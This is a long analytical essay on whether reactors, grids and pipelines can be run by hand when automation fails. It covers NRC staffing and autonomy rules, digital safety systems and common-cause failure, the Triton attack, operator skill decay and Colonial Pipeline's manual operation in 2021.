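Staffing may not explain why this plant was out for four days while the staffed Polish plant had only a short outage. The site may have been empty, but the owner may also have been waiting for a spare part or have kept the plant off while investigators worked. The case shows that a small generator can be out for days without anyone outside the industry noticing. This suggests that the grid can cope with such a loss, but also that similar cases may go unpublished.

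### Reactors without a crew

Unlike a solar farm, a large nuclear reactor has licensed operators in its control room at all hours. They can stop the chain reaction within seconds by pressing a button that sends neutron-absorbing rods into the core. A protection system can also do this automatically, and at some plants that system is now digital.

Used reactor fuel is radioactive, so it keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. Just after shutdown it gives off 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full heat output, and a day later about half a percent. For a reactor that produces 3,400 megawatts of heat, that is more than 200 megawatts at first and still around 17 the next day. A large reactor therefore needs working pumps or stored water to carry the heat away, and usually people, long after someone has shut it down.

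The argument for running small reactors with few or no staff starts from how little heat they produce. *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules*, from the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes a microreactor as one that generates 20 megawatts of electricity or less. A 20-megawatt reactor has about a sixtieth of the output of a large modern unit. It would produce perhaps 60 megawatts of heat while running, about 4 just after shutdown and 0.3 a day later. Designers hope that so little heat can escape through the reactor's walls without pumps or operators.

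A round-the-clock crew of the usual size could also make a microreactor too expensive for the mines and isolated towns that might want one. A large reactor produces some 60 times as much electricity over which to spread the crew's wages.

### What the US rules now allow

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has finished one rule that permits smaller crews and proposed another that would go further. The finished rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 and supports reduced staffing for operations and security, according to the American Nuclear Society. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* also lists remote operation among the options the rule opens.

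Part 53 distinguishes "interaction-dependent-mitigation" plants, where operators have to act to limit the harm from some accidents, from "self-reliant-mitigation" plants, where the safety case doesn't count on any human action. The second kind may use generally licensed operators, as explained in *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a guide by the law firm Perkins Coie. The company trains and qualifies these operators under a general licence, so the NRC doesn't license them individually.

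People keep some powers under the rule. Each plant must maintain the crew set out in its NRC-approved staffing plan, according to the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*. With narrow exceptions, only licensed operators may handle the controls. A licensed operator must normally supervise in person when workers load fuel or otherwise alter the core. In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions to protect the public, but only after a suitably licensed person approves.

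Under the eCFR text, a reactor may adjust its output to follow demand as long as an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system with extra-conservative limits can immediately block an unsafe request. A human is therefore now optional for this routine decision.

The proposed rule, Part 57, covers microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. It would let companies apply to run them remotely or autonomously, and would adjust staffing requirements to match operators' smaller role, according to the NRC's *Proposed Part 57*. Targeted inspections would replace full-time resident inspectors. One licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet, according to Power Magazine.

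Companies cannot use Part 57 yet. Comments closed on 15 June 2026, and the NRC had specifically asked for views on remote and autonomous operation, among other topics, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. In the spring, Canary Media expected a final version within a few months (*Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules*). The rule was apparently still pending in late October. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that the NRC then described its rule on using test data from government reactors as the first major reactor change it had completed under the 2025 executive order behind Part 57.

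### Is an empty reactor site a good idea?

The NRC argues that requirements should match the hazard. Canary Media reports that both rules limit the radiation dose from an accident to 1 rem, about the dose from a CT scan, and that Part 57 lets developers choose how to meet that limit. If a reactor can meet it without human action, an operator on site adds cost and another source of mistakes. This argument has some merit, since a spillway is better than an attendant at stopping a reservoir from overflowing, and a core that cools itself would be better than a crew trying to start a pump in time.

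The conclusion "no human action needed" covers only the accidents that someone analysed. Taum Sauk also had backup sensors that, on paper, would have stopped the pumps, but they didn't because a wall had sunk and a set of gauges had come loose. People visiting the site found the loose gauges. Designers of small reactors may well have anticipated more problems than the designers of a 1960s reservoir did, but there is no operating record to check their work against, because no commercial microreactor was operating anywhere in the spring of 2026, according to SEJ.

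Fleet operation raises a second objection. One operator can look after ten reactors while problems come one at a time, but a fault in shared software or in the link to the control room could affect all ten at once. The operator would then be in the same position as the company with 30 solar farms and one crew. The reactors might also be near many people, since the NRC's proposal allows for sites within population centres.

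How much this matters depends on whether the reactor really does shut down and cool itself. If it does, ten simultaneous failures would cause ten power cuts but no radiation accidents, and the case for leaving the sites unstaffed is fairly strong. Someone would still have to restart the reactor, though. An Arctic mining town that gets all its electricity and heat from one microreactor would need a licensed operator with a working link to it, or someone who can fly in before the pipes freeze.

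## Safety systems: from mechanical and hardwired to digital

The case for leaving a small reactor unattended depends on equipment that acts without an operator. Utilities already use such equipment widely, because an operator may be too far away to act in time or may be relying on a wrong reading. A safety device helps only if it doesn't depend on whatever has gone wrong.

### From a spring to a computer

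Suppose a pump is filling a steel vessel with water. The PLC should stop the pump at a pressure of 8 bar, but its sensor has stuck at 6, so the pump keeps running. The vessel will burst somewhere above 12 bar.

A pressure relief valve can prevent excess pressure without a programmable logic controller (PLC). A spring holds a disc over an opening in the vessel. If the valve is set to 10 bar, water at that pressure lifts the disc and escapes until the pressure drops. The valve needs no software or electricity, and nobody can change the spring's setting remotely. But it protects only against excess pressure, and only if it can release water as fast as the pump supplies it. It can also corrode shut.

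Relief valves that depend on electricity are more complex. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an electrically operated relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor for more than two hours. The light in the control room showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open, so when the light went out, operators believed the valve had closed.

A hardwired trip stops the pump before the relief valve has to open. A pressure switch on the vessel, separate from the PLC's sensor, opens at 9 bar. The switch is part of the circuit that holds the motor starter closed, so the starter releases and the pump stops, even if the PLC is still sending a run command. Engineers usually wire the circuit so that the pump runs only while current flows through it, which means a broken wire also stops the pump. None of this uses software, but a technician who bypassed the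 switch during maintenance and forgot to reconnect it would disable the trip without anyone noticing.

A safety instrumented system can handle more complicated decisions. For the vessel, it might have three pressure sensors of its own, a unit called a logic solver that compares their readings, and a valve to shut off the supply. If two of the three sensors show too much pressure, the logic solver closes the valve, so one faulty sensor cannot cause or prevent a shutdown. Manufacturers once built logic solvers from relays or fixed electronic circuits, and some still do, but most new ones are computers. The trip then depends on software, which should be different from the PLC's.

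Protective relays do a similar job on the power grid. When a tree falls on a line, the current may rise to many times its normal level. A transformer at the substation sends the relay a small, proportional copy of that current. If the current passes a limit, the relay connects a battery to the breaker's trip coil, and the breaker disconnects the line, often within a tenth of a second. In an old relay, the current turns a metal disc or pulls a lever. A modern relay measures the current and uses software to decide whether to trip.

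A crew can open a breaker by hand, but far too slowly to clear a fault, so it cannot do the job of a protective relay. Re-energising a line without working relays risks destroying equipment or starting a fire. A grid run manually therefore still needs automatic protection, which is digital on much of a modern grid.

### What the computer does better

A safety device may do nothing for years, so a failure can stay hidden until someone tests or needs the device. If technicians test a relay every two years, a random failure goes unnoticed for a year on average. A digital relay that checks itself every minute would detect the same failure in about 30 seconds, if its checks cover that kind of failure.

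The NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) approved a digital protection system for two reactors in Pennsylvania and let the system's self-tests replace many manual tests. It kept manual tests for some of the parts that bring signals into the computers and for the relays between the computers and the plant's equipment, because the software can't fully check them.

Digital equipment is also more precise. *Common Cause Failure Evaluation of High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (Shorthill, Chen and Lawrence, 2022) lists accuracy and the ability to record and display large amounts of data among its benefits. Analog circuits drift with age and temperature, so technicians have to keep readjusting them. Sensor records also help staff work out why a plant shut down.

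Spare parts are another reason to replace older systems. Limerick's reactors entered service in 1986 and 1990, and the market for electronics of that age is small. American nuclear plants have nevertheless kept much of their old equipment. *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024), from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, attributes this to regulatory barriers that had "largely precluded" modernising the most important safety systems. That these plants still use analog controls is therefore weak evidence that engineers prefer them.

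The reduction in false trips is the hardest of these benefits to judge. A false trip costs a plant money and stresses its equipment, and staff who see many may start to distrust the safety system. Voting among several sensors helps prevent false trips, but engineers can also build the voting from relays, as they did at Limerick.

Limerick's old logic puts four sensors into two pairs and shuts the reactor down when at least one sensor in each pair signals a shutdown. For most functions, the new logic requires signals from any two of the four. Two sensors can fail in six possible combinations. If both fail to respond, two of those combinations block a shutdown under the old logic and none do under the new. If both wrongly signal a shutdown, four combinations shut the reactor down under the old logic and all six do under the new. The new logic is better at stopping the reactor when necessary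 but, on its own, slightly worse at avoiding false shutdowns. Any reduction in false shutdowns has to come from finding a faulty sensor sooner and excluding its signal.

### When two barriers share a fault

Having two devices protects well against wear, because they seldom wear out at the same time. Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain errors, and two computers running the same faulty program can both fail in the same situation. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

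Common-cause failures can happen without software, as when the gauges at Taum Sauk came loose together and all read too low. But Dorman (2022), then the NRC's senior staff official, gives two reasons in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* why digital systems raise the concern. They depend on software, and they let engineers combine functions that analog equipment kept apart. Zhang, Bao and colleagues, in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, add that most redundant designs use similar digital platforms or software.

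Suppose, using invented figures, that a plant has two barriers against an accident, and each fails 1 in 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1 in 10,000 times (1/100 × 1/100).

Suppose both barriers run the same software, and an error in it disables both on 1 in 1,000 occasions. Each barrier still fails 1 time in 100 overall, so testing them separately would show no difference. But both fail together on about 1 in 925 occasions, nearly eleven times as often as if they failed independently. Improving the barriers one at a time hardly helps, because even if engineers removed nine-tenths of the faults that the barriers don't share, both would still fail together on about 1 in 1,000 occasions.

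A third barrier that doesn't use the software helps much more, even if it isn't very reliable. If the operators have a separate manual control and use it successfully nine times out of ten, all three barriers fail together on only about 1 in 9,250 occasions. This assumes that the operators know something is wrong. If the software error also puts a normal-looking reading on their screen, they may never use the control, so they need an independent display as well.

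Each digital barrier may be much more reliable than the analog one it replaces. But in this example, the digital pair is less reliable than the original independent pair whenever the shared error occurs on more than 1 in 10,000 occasions. Nobody knows that probability well. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to estimate with confidence how often digital common-cause failures occur. NRC staff would therefore accept a deliberately pessimistic estimate, but not a company's claim that careful design had made such a failure rare enough in a major safety system.

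### The American rule on manual controls

US nuclear policy has required an independent manual control since 1993. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed the policy that April in a paper, SECY-93-087, and the commissioners approved a modified version. A company that wants a digital safety system must assess whether the plant has enough different layers of protection. It must also analyse what would happen if a shared fault disabled the system during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needs another means of protection that the same fault is unlikely to affect.

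The policy separately requires displays and manual controls in the main control room that are independent of the digital safety system and different in design. The controls must work at "system level", which means that one action starts a whole function, such as emergency cooling, so operators don't have to start every pump and open every valve separately. Dorman's paper lists five functions that they must cover:

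- controlling the nuclear reaction
- removing heat from the core
- keeping enough water in the reactor
- closing off the containment building
- keeping that building intact

The commissioners decided in 1993 that these controls don't have to be hardwired. *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Veil, 2023), a memo from the head of the NRC's reactor office, confirmed that the decision still applied. A screen connected to a different computer system could therefore meet the requirement. It would protect operators from an error in the main safety software, but less well from an intruder who had got into both systems.

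Dorman's 2022 paper, SECY-22-0076, proposed relaxing another part of the policy. Until then, a plant needed a different way of protecting the reactor if a shared fault could disable a safety function. Under the proposal, a company could use risk estimates to argue that it didn't need a separate automatic backup. This could be reasonable where a backup would add complexity and prevent very few accidents.

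The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted the same flexibility for the manual controls, but NRC staff refused. Dorman wrote that operators couldn't perform the critical safety functions by hand without independent displays and controls if a shared fault disabled the digital system. A company could still ask for an exemption in a particular case, and staff would inform the commissioners before deciding.

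The commissioners approved the proposal on 25 May 2023 with edits that gave the industry some of what it wanted. The revised policy still requires independent displays and manual controls by default, but now for "risk-informed critical safety functions". It also lets a company "propose a different approach" if the plant design is just as safe.

Some flexibility probably makes sense. Dorman pointed out that the policy assumes a plant has a main control room, which a remotely operated microreactor might lack. A reactor that shuts down and cools itself also needs fewer controls than a large one. But the argument for a manual control is strongest when the designers have overlooked something, and a risk estimate can't include a fault nobody has thought of. It would help to know how often the NRC accepts an alternative, and on what evidence, but there doesn't seem to be a published count.

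### What remains manual at Limerick

Limerick is the first operating US plant that the NRC has authorised to replace several analog safety systems with one digital protection system, according to NRC (2026). The agency approved the change on 2 January 2026, more than three years after the plant's owner, Constellation, first applied. Constellation (2026) puts the cost of the project at $167 million. NRC (2026) also notes that much of the American fleet still relies on analog controls.

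The new system combines several functions that once had separate control equipment. Constellation's *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply Risk Informed Completion Time* (2026), filed in July, lists these as shutting down the reactor, closing valves on pipes leading out of it, starting emergency cooling, controlling a smaller cooling system for when the reactor is cut off from its normal one, and stopping certain pumps near the end of a fuel cycle. Combining these functions makes testing and maintenance easier, but it also means one software error can affect more of them.

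A second digital system of a different design can start protective functions if a shared fault disables the main one. Operators also have independent displays and controls. NRC staff relied on both when they evaluated the electronic modules that pass commands to pumps and valves. They found that testing had made common-cause failures in the modules less likely but had not ruled them all out. They accepted the design partly because operators had independent controls and knew the plant's other equipment in detail.

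Operators used to start a safety function manually by pressing a button. They will normally do so from the protection system's own displays, using a separate switch to confirm the action. The independent controls matter because the new method depends on software that a common-cause failure would disable. The project replaces the control logic but not the plant's pumps and valves, so workers can presumably still operate by hand whatever they could before.

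The NRC also let Constellation move the requirements for all 14 manual functions, including manual shutdown of the reactor, out of Limerick's technical specifications and into documents under the company's own control. The technical specifications are the part of the licence that Constellation cannot change without NRC approval. The manual functions remain, and Constellation must still test them under its quality assurance programme.

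NRC staff gave several reasons for this: the plant's accident analysis doesn't rely on the manual functions, they contribute little to its estimated risk, and the new system should detect a fault in the displays by itself. These reasons are consistent with the 2022 argument for manual controls, because an ordinary accident analysis assumes that enough of the automatic equipment works, whereas the common-cause policy considers what happens if it doesn't. Still, the NRC has given up some direct control over equipment that would matter most when the automatic system fails, a small loss that wouldn't show up in a count of the control room's switches.

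Constellation had not tried any of this in operation at Limerick by the summer of 2026. Its *Supplement to License Amendment Request to Revise the Licensing and Design Basis* (2024) planned the first installation at Unit 1 in 2026. But Constellation (2026) listed work on the cooling towers and generator during that unit's spring refuelling outage and didn't mention the protection system. In its July filing, the company still described the installation as a future event. If crews did not install the system in the spring, Unit 1's next regular opportunity would be around 2028, since the company says the unit is ready for another 24 months of operation.

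The July filing also shows how little data there is on failures. Reviewers examined Constellation's risk model of the digital system in 2024 and raised 12 problems. Three were still open after a second review in 2025, and two of those can't be resolved until the system has run at the plant long enough to provide operating experience.

### Triton

Estimates of common-cause failure usually cover mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance. In 2017, an incident at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed that deliberate interference can also make a safety system fail.

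The plant's safety system shut down part of the process in June of that year. Staff treated the shutdown as an equipment fault and restarted. A second shutdown followed in August, and this time the company brought in outside investigators. They found that intruders had put malicious software on the safety system, which researchers named Triton. The shutdowns were apparently a side effect of the intrusion, and nobody was hurt.

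Both times, the safety system detected a fault in itself and put the plant into a safe state, as its designers intended. But it would be unwise to rely on an intruder making another mistake. Someone who can alter a safety system might be able to stop it from acting when the process becomes dangerous, and the operators might not find out until they needed it.

Standards bodies had begun to address this before the attack. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61511, the main international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. Its 2016 edition requires companies to assess the security risks to these systems as well as the chance of random failure. In 2019, the IEC followed with IEC TR 63069, which gives guidance on keeping security weaknesses from undermining safety functions.

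Triton shows that a system called "separate" and "safety" isn't necessarily independent, though one case can't show how often such attacks succeed. A spring-loaded relief valve at the same plant would still have opened at its set pressure, because it had no software for an attacker to alter.

### Designing around the worst outcome

Idaho National Laboratory developed consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, a method based on this difference. A utility first chooses a few events it could not tolerate, such as the loss of a large transformer that would take more than a year to replace. It then works out which equipment, people and suppliers each event depends on, and how a capable adversary might cause it. Finally, engineers change the equipment or procedures so that the event can't happen, or does much less damage, even after an intruder gets in.

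The laboratory also promotes cyber-informed engineering, a broader approach that applies the same thinking from the start of a project. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)* describes it as building cybersecurity into the "conception, design, build, and operation" of any physical system with digital monitoring or control.

In the pump and vessel example, an ordinary security project might restrict who can log in to the PLC and watch for suspicious commands. An engineer using the laboratory's approach would also ask why the pump can produce more pressure than the vessel can hold. A smaller pump or a stronger vessel would remove the danger whatever the PLC did. The spillway at the rebuilt Taum Sauk reservoir works on the same principle, although its designers were responding to an accident.

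The approach works best when the danger has a physical limit, such as a maximum pressure, water level or speed. It is less useful for keeping a service running. For example, a valve or spring cannot match the output of a country's power stations to demand, which requires people with working instruments and some way to communicate.

Government support for the approach is growing. The US Department of Energy published a national strategy for it in June 2022. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives state governments a scoring system for grant applications, so they can consider this kind of engineering when they fund energy projects. The guide also includes a use case called "Day Without Automation". There seems to be no public figure for how many utilities have changed a design as a result of these efforts.

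### The law on analog backups

Congress took up the same question for the power grid after the 2015 attack in Ukraine, where crews restored the supply by hand. Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman had already argued in a paper that year for simpler controls on the most important grid equipment. According to E&E News, they wrote that the old analog relays "were as reliable as the day was long". They recalled a worker called Fred, who slept at his substation and changed a setting when someone told him to. They proposed hiring a few more workers like him, or installing backup controls that nobody could reach from outside.

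Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, called it "a step backward" to pursue manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence. He wanted utilities to use better patches and more secure software. This is a strong objection to replacing the whole grid with old equipment, since utilities would lose the self-tests and struggle to get parts. But Assante and his co-authors proposed something closer to a few simple backups at the most important sites, and the objection is weaker there. A utility can patch its software and also keep a hardwired control, though it then has to pay for both and train people to use both.

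Senators introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in June 2016 to have government laboratories test "analog and nondigital" controls. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) argued that the attack on Ukraine's grid "could well have been worse", and noted that the grid relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did. Congress passed a version of the bill in December 2019 as Section 5726 of the annual defence act.

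The law set up a voluntary two-year pilot programme for companies. The Senate version authorised up to $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports. It gave federal agencies no new power to regulate, so the laboratories could only make recommendations based on what they learned. In *King Legislation Protecting Energy Grid from Cyberattacks Included in Finalized 2020 Defense*, Senator King's office gave analog devices as an example of the technology the laboratories would test for isolating the most critical systems.

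*CESER's Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (Department of Energy, 2022) describes the work of participants from 35 organisations. They identified 20 categories of security weakness in industrial control systems, compiled a searchable table of more than 75 standards, drew up model designs for arranging a utility's control systems securely, and wrote the national engineering strategy. Utilities can use all of this, and an international standards group has taken up some of it. But the department's summary includes no test of an analog relay or a manual control, and no estimate of the cost of installing either.

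Those results may be in the programme's final report. The Department of Energy's undated web page *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force* lists that report as "coming soon". Until such results are published, a utility deciding whether to keep its old relays as a backup has to weigh their maintenance cost without public test data from the programme that Congress created to study the question.

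## Staff, skill and practice

A hand control is useless unless someone can reach it and knows how to use it. Assante, Roxey and Bochman wanted more workers like Fred as well as simpler equipment.

If a station on a fuel pipeline loses its remote controls, a technician may have to close the outlet valve by hand. Closing it too quickly stops a column of liquid that may weigh thousands of tonnes, and the surge in pressure can burst the pipe. The handwheel has no label explaining how to close the valve safely, so the technician has to know how fast to turn it, what the gauges should read, whether the pumps upstream have stopped, and whom to call to find out.

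### How many people one post takes

A utility needs 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks to keep one post staffed for all 168 hours of the week, and 42 people for ten posts. These figures exclude leave, sickness and training. If those take up eight weeks a year, each employee works 1,760 of the year's 8,760 hours, and each post needs about five people.

People work longer hours in an emergency, but only up to a limit. The US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), has guidance for controllers, the employees who run pipelines from control rooms. For controllers who work outside ordinary office hours, PHMSA (2018) suggests no more than 14 duty hours in a day and 65 in any seven days, which allows seven 8-hour shifts, six 10-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts. If field staff worked five 12-hour shifts a week, staffing a post around the clock would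 take 2.8 people. Two people could cover it by alternating 12-hour shifts, but only for about five days.

Colonial Pipeline's figures give a sense of scale. Blount (2021), in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, put the company's workforce at about 950 people and its delivery points at about 260. If one person had to be at every delivery point, the sums would be:

| Working pattern | People for one post | For ten posts | For 260 posts |
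|---|---|---|---|
| 40-hour weeks | 4.2 | 42 | 1,092 |
| 40-hour weeks, with eight weeks a year for leave, sickness and training | About 5 | About 50 | About 1,300 |
| Five 12-hour shifts a week | 2.8 | 28 | 728 |
| 12-hour shifts every day, for a few days | 2 | 20 | 520 |

If people worked ordinary hours, staffing the delivery points alone would take more than Colonial's entire workforce. Even the emergency shift pattern, worked for a few days, would take more than half of it. The real number could be lower, because one crew can serve several delivery points in turn, or higher, because the pump stations also need people.

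The length of the emergency matters as much as the number of sites. A utility might run ten posts over a weekend with 20 people, but it would need 40 or 50 to run them for several months. Weiss's unnamed utility, which took about four months to recover its SCADA system, would have had to staff for the longer period. Power companies lend each other line crews after storms, which helps as long as the lenders aren't dealing with the same emergency.

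### Who is retiring

No country seems to publish how many utility employees can run their equipment by hand. The available figures cover jobs and ages. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has for several years projected falling employment among water-treatment operators and power-plant operators, and gives automation as one reason.

The Canadian Electricity Association expects nearly half of utility workers to reach retirement age within a decade, according to the sponsored article in T&D World, though a shortage of workers is part of the article's sales pitch. The US Environmental Protection Agency has put the share of American water industry operators eligible to retire within ten years at about a third.

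Some of this is ordinary turnover. If careers last 40 years and employees' ages are evenly spread, a quarter of any workforce reaches retirement age each decade. The Canadian figure of nearly half is almost double that rate and, if it is right, would be a real problem for recruitment. The American figure of a third is somewhat above the rate and would be a milder problem.

Neither figure measures how much manual skill utilities are losing, because that depends on when each one automated. Los Angeles finished converting its staffed substations in the 1980s. Someone who was 25 in 1985 is now 66, so the city has probably already lost most of the people who ran those stations by hand. As more staff retire over the next decade, it will lose other knowledge, such as which switches stick and which drawings are wrong. In Quảng Trị, field staff did all the switching by hand until about ten years ago,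 so many of them should still be in mid-career.

A utility can replace a retired employee within months if it can find a recruit. But the recruit will learn to run the equipment by hand only if the utility provides chances to practice, and these are rare in an automated plant.

### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where computers were taking over control and operators were becoming supervisors.

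She argued that designers automate a plant partly because they consider people unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with the rest. In practice this means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited research which found that even a motivated person can't watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect the event instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm has failed.

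Taking over is harder still, because it requires a skill that fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few small adjustments, while someone out of practice tends to push it too far, wait for the result and then overcorrect. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in to take over an automated plant doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so they also need more skill than ordinary manual running required.

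Bainbridge's most relevant warning for utilities was that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Blount told senators much the same about pipelines 38 years later.

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or training them on simulators where that was impossible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Her last irony is that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Managers will also find that spending hardest to justify for these systems.

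Automation can still make a plant safer even if its operators lose practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant under manual control has 100 upsets a year and its well-practised operators fail to correct 5 percent of them, leaving five uncorrected. Automation cuts the upsets to five, but the operators are now out of practice and fail to correct 40 percent, leaving two uncorrected. The plant has fewer bad outcomes although its operators are eight times as likely to fail when they have to step in. This calculation works for faults that happen one at a time. It is much less reassuring for a failure that affects every site on the same day, because the utility then depends on out-of-practice operators everywhere at once.

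### How fast does manual skill fade?

Bainbridge reasoned from observation and had few measurements of how quickly people lose a skill. Researchers have since made many such measurements, though mostly outside utilities.

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 studies. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations, which put the average person below roughly 92 percent of people who had just finished training. Performance declined less on physical tasks than on mental ones.

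Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even when they said they seldom practised. But without the automatic systems, they made more serious mistakes in keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

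*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) is less reassuring about handling. It measured how far 126 airline pilots strayed from the correct path when they flew a landing approach by hand using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Pilots were not randomly assigned to long-haul or short-haul flying, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But with 126 pilots, this is stronger evidence on handling than a study of 16.

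Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting Skill Decay*, taught volunteers a start-up procedure for a simulated wastewater plant and tested them again two weeks later. Those who had practised it once in between kept more of the skill than those who had no refresher. The two-week gap is much shorter than the years that may pass between real emergencies.

The difference these experiments found between manual and mental skills probably applies to substations and pumping stations too. Turning a crank or opening a breaker is a simple physical task that maintenance crews do regularly. Knowing what to open next, what the pressure should be and whether to trust a gauge takes the kind of mental skill that faded in the experiments. Crews would need that skill most if the control room could no longer tell them these things.

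The speed at which pilots lose manual skill is harder to apply to utilities. Pilots have to make continuous corrections within seconds, while many utility processes allow minutes, enough time to read a procedure or phone a colleague. But airline pilots typically return to a simulator about every six months for a check, and few utility field workers have anything comparable for running a site by hand. A utility could test its crews' manual skill at little cost by choosing some stations at random, asking the crews to run each one locally for an hour, and recording how many needed help. There don't seem to be any published results from such a trial.

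### Five days at Colonial

Colonial Pipeline's shutdown in May 2021 is the best-documented case of a large utility finding out how much manual skill it had left. Just before 5 a.m. on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on an office system and told the operations supervisor at the control centre, who ordered the whole pipeline shut down. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, testified that everyone at Colonial, including field operators, had the authority to stop work they considered unsafe.

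The order to shut down the pipeline came before anyone knew how far the intruders had got. It was meant to keep malicious software out of the operational technology that ran the pipeline, if it wasn't there already. Blount told senators that even a one percent chance that the software was there justified the shutdown, according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

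Employees had stopped the line within 15 minutes of starting the shutdown, but nobody had ever restarted all 5,500 miles after days at a standstill. Blount said the system had been completely down only once before, for a couple of hours around midnight at the start of 2000, when companies feared that the date change would crash their computers. Hurricanes had sometimes closed part of it, so the staff had practised stopping and had restarted sections.

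Colonial began manual operation on its smaller lines and had some local ones running by hand within hours, with help from Mandiant, a security company it had hired to investigate. Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*, a series of notices, records the progress that week. On Sunday the four main lines were still down, but some laterals, the smaller lines between terminals and delivery points, were working. On Monday evening the company announced that one main line, Line 4, which runs from Greensboro, North Carolina, to Woodbine, Maryland, was also running under manual control. By Tuesday Colonial had more laterals running by hand and was giving priority to places that were short of fuel or had no other pipeline.

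In the four and a half days between the shutdown and late Tuesday afternoon, Colonial delivered about 967,000 barrels, or 41 million gallons. It normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, or some 450 million over that period, so deliveries were at about 9 percent of normal. Colonial didn't say how much of that fuel moved under manual control, so manual operation accounted for at most 9 percent of normal deliveries.

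Limited fuel supply, as well as a lack of skilled people, could explain the low figure. Colonial Pipeline said Line 4 could run only "while existing inventory is available". With the main lines from the Gulf Coast refineries closed, the segments further along could move only the fuel already in nearby tanks. More experienced operators at Greensboro would not have refilled those tanks, because the company would also have had to run the long main lines by hand, with people at many stations coordinating their pumps.

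The field staff also had to read gauges and patrol the pipeline. The company had more than 50 people walking and driving about 5,000 miles of it each day. These jobs probably needed many of the people who could have run stations.

Colonial began restarting the full system at about five on Wednesday afternoon. By Thursday afternoon it was delivering to every market it serves, and the following Monday it reported normal volumes. Repairing the computers took less than a week, which supports the operations team's view that repair would be quicker than extending manual operation to the whole line. Choosing repair was reasonable given that the damage was in the office systems and the investigators had found no intruder in the OT. If the OT had been damaged too, repair might have taken far longer, and extending manual operation could have been quicker.

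Blount told senators that the people with manual experience were retiring, but that Colonial still had "that last bit of that generation", and that these employees had made the manual operation in May possible. If he was right, the company would have done worse ten years later, even with the same valves and gauges. He did not say how many of these employees Colonial had.

Blount said at the hearing that more than 100 people worked in IT, roughly one employee in nine. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress, Colonial said that its IT team had nearly doubled and its IT spending had risen by over 50 percent in the past few years. Colonial offered no count of employees who could work without the computers, but it was answering a senator's question about cybersecurity, which wouldn't normally cover field crews. Blount promised that Colonial would look at its capability for manual operation,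 but the company doesn't appear to have published what it found.

### A yearly test

In December 2009, a PHMSA rule on control rooms gave American pipeline companies a legal duty to prepare for manual operation. The Federal Register's *Pipeline Safety* (2009) calls the control room the "brain" of many pipeline systems, and the rule covers what companies must do to support the people who work there.

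Under 49 CFR 195.446(c)(3), fuel pipeline companies must "test and verify an internal communication plan to provide adequate means for manual operation" at least once each calendar year, with no more than 15 months between tests (eCFR, *Control room management*). Companies had to comply by August 2012. Natural gas pipelines have a matching rule.

The wording is ambiguous. A company must test a communication plan that provides the means for manual operation. This could mean that it must check the phones or that it must be able to run the pipeline by hand.

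PHMSA's guidance falls between the two interpretations. It describes the test as a drill for losing all SCADA functions. Staff have to show that they can talk to each other and pass on gauge readings, and they shouldn't use equipment that would probably be unavailable in a real failure. The company must also confirm that it can get enough qualified people to the right places in time. It doesn't have to try every manual operation, only a representative sample of the processes and equipment it would use.

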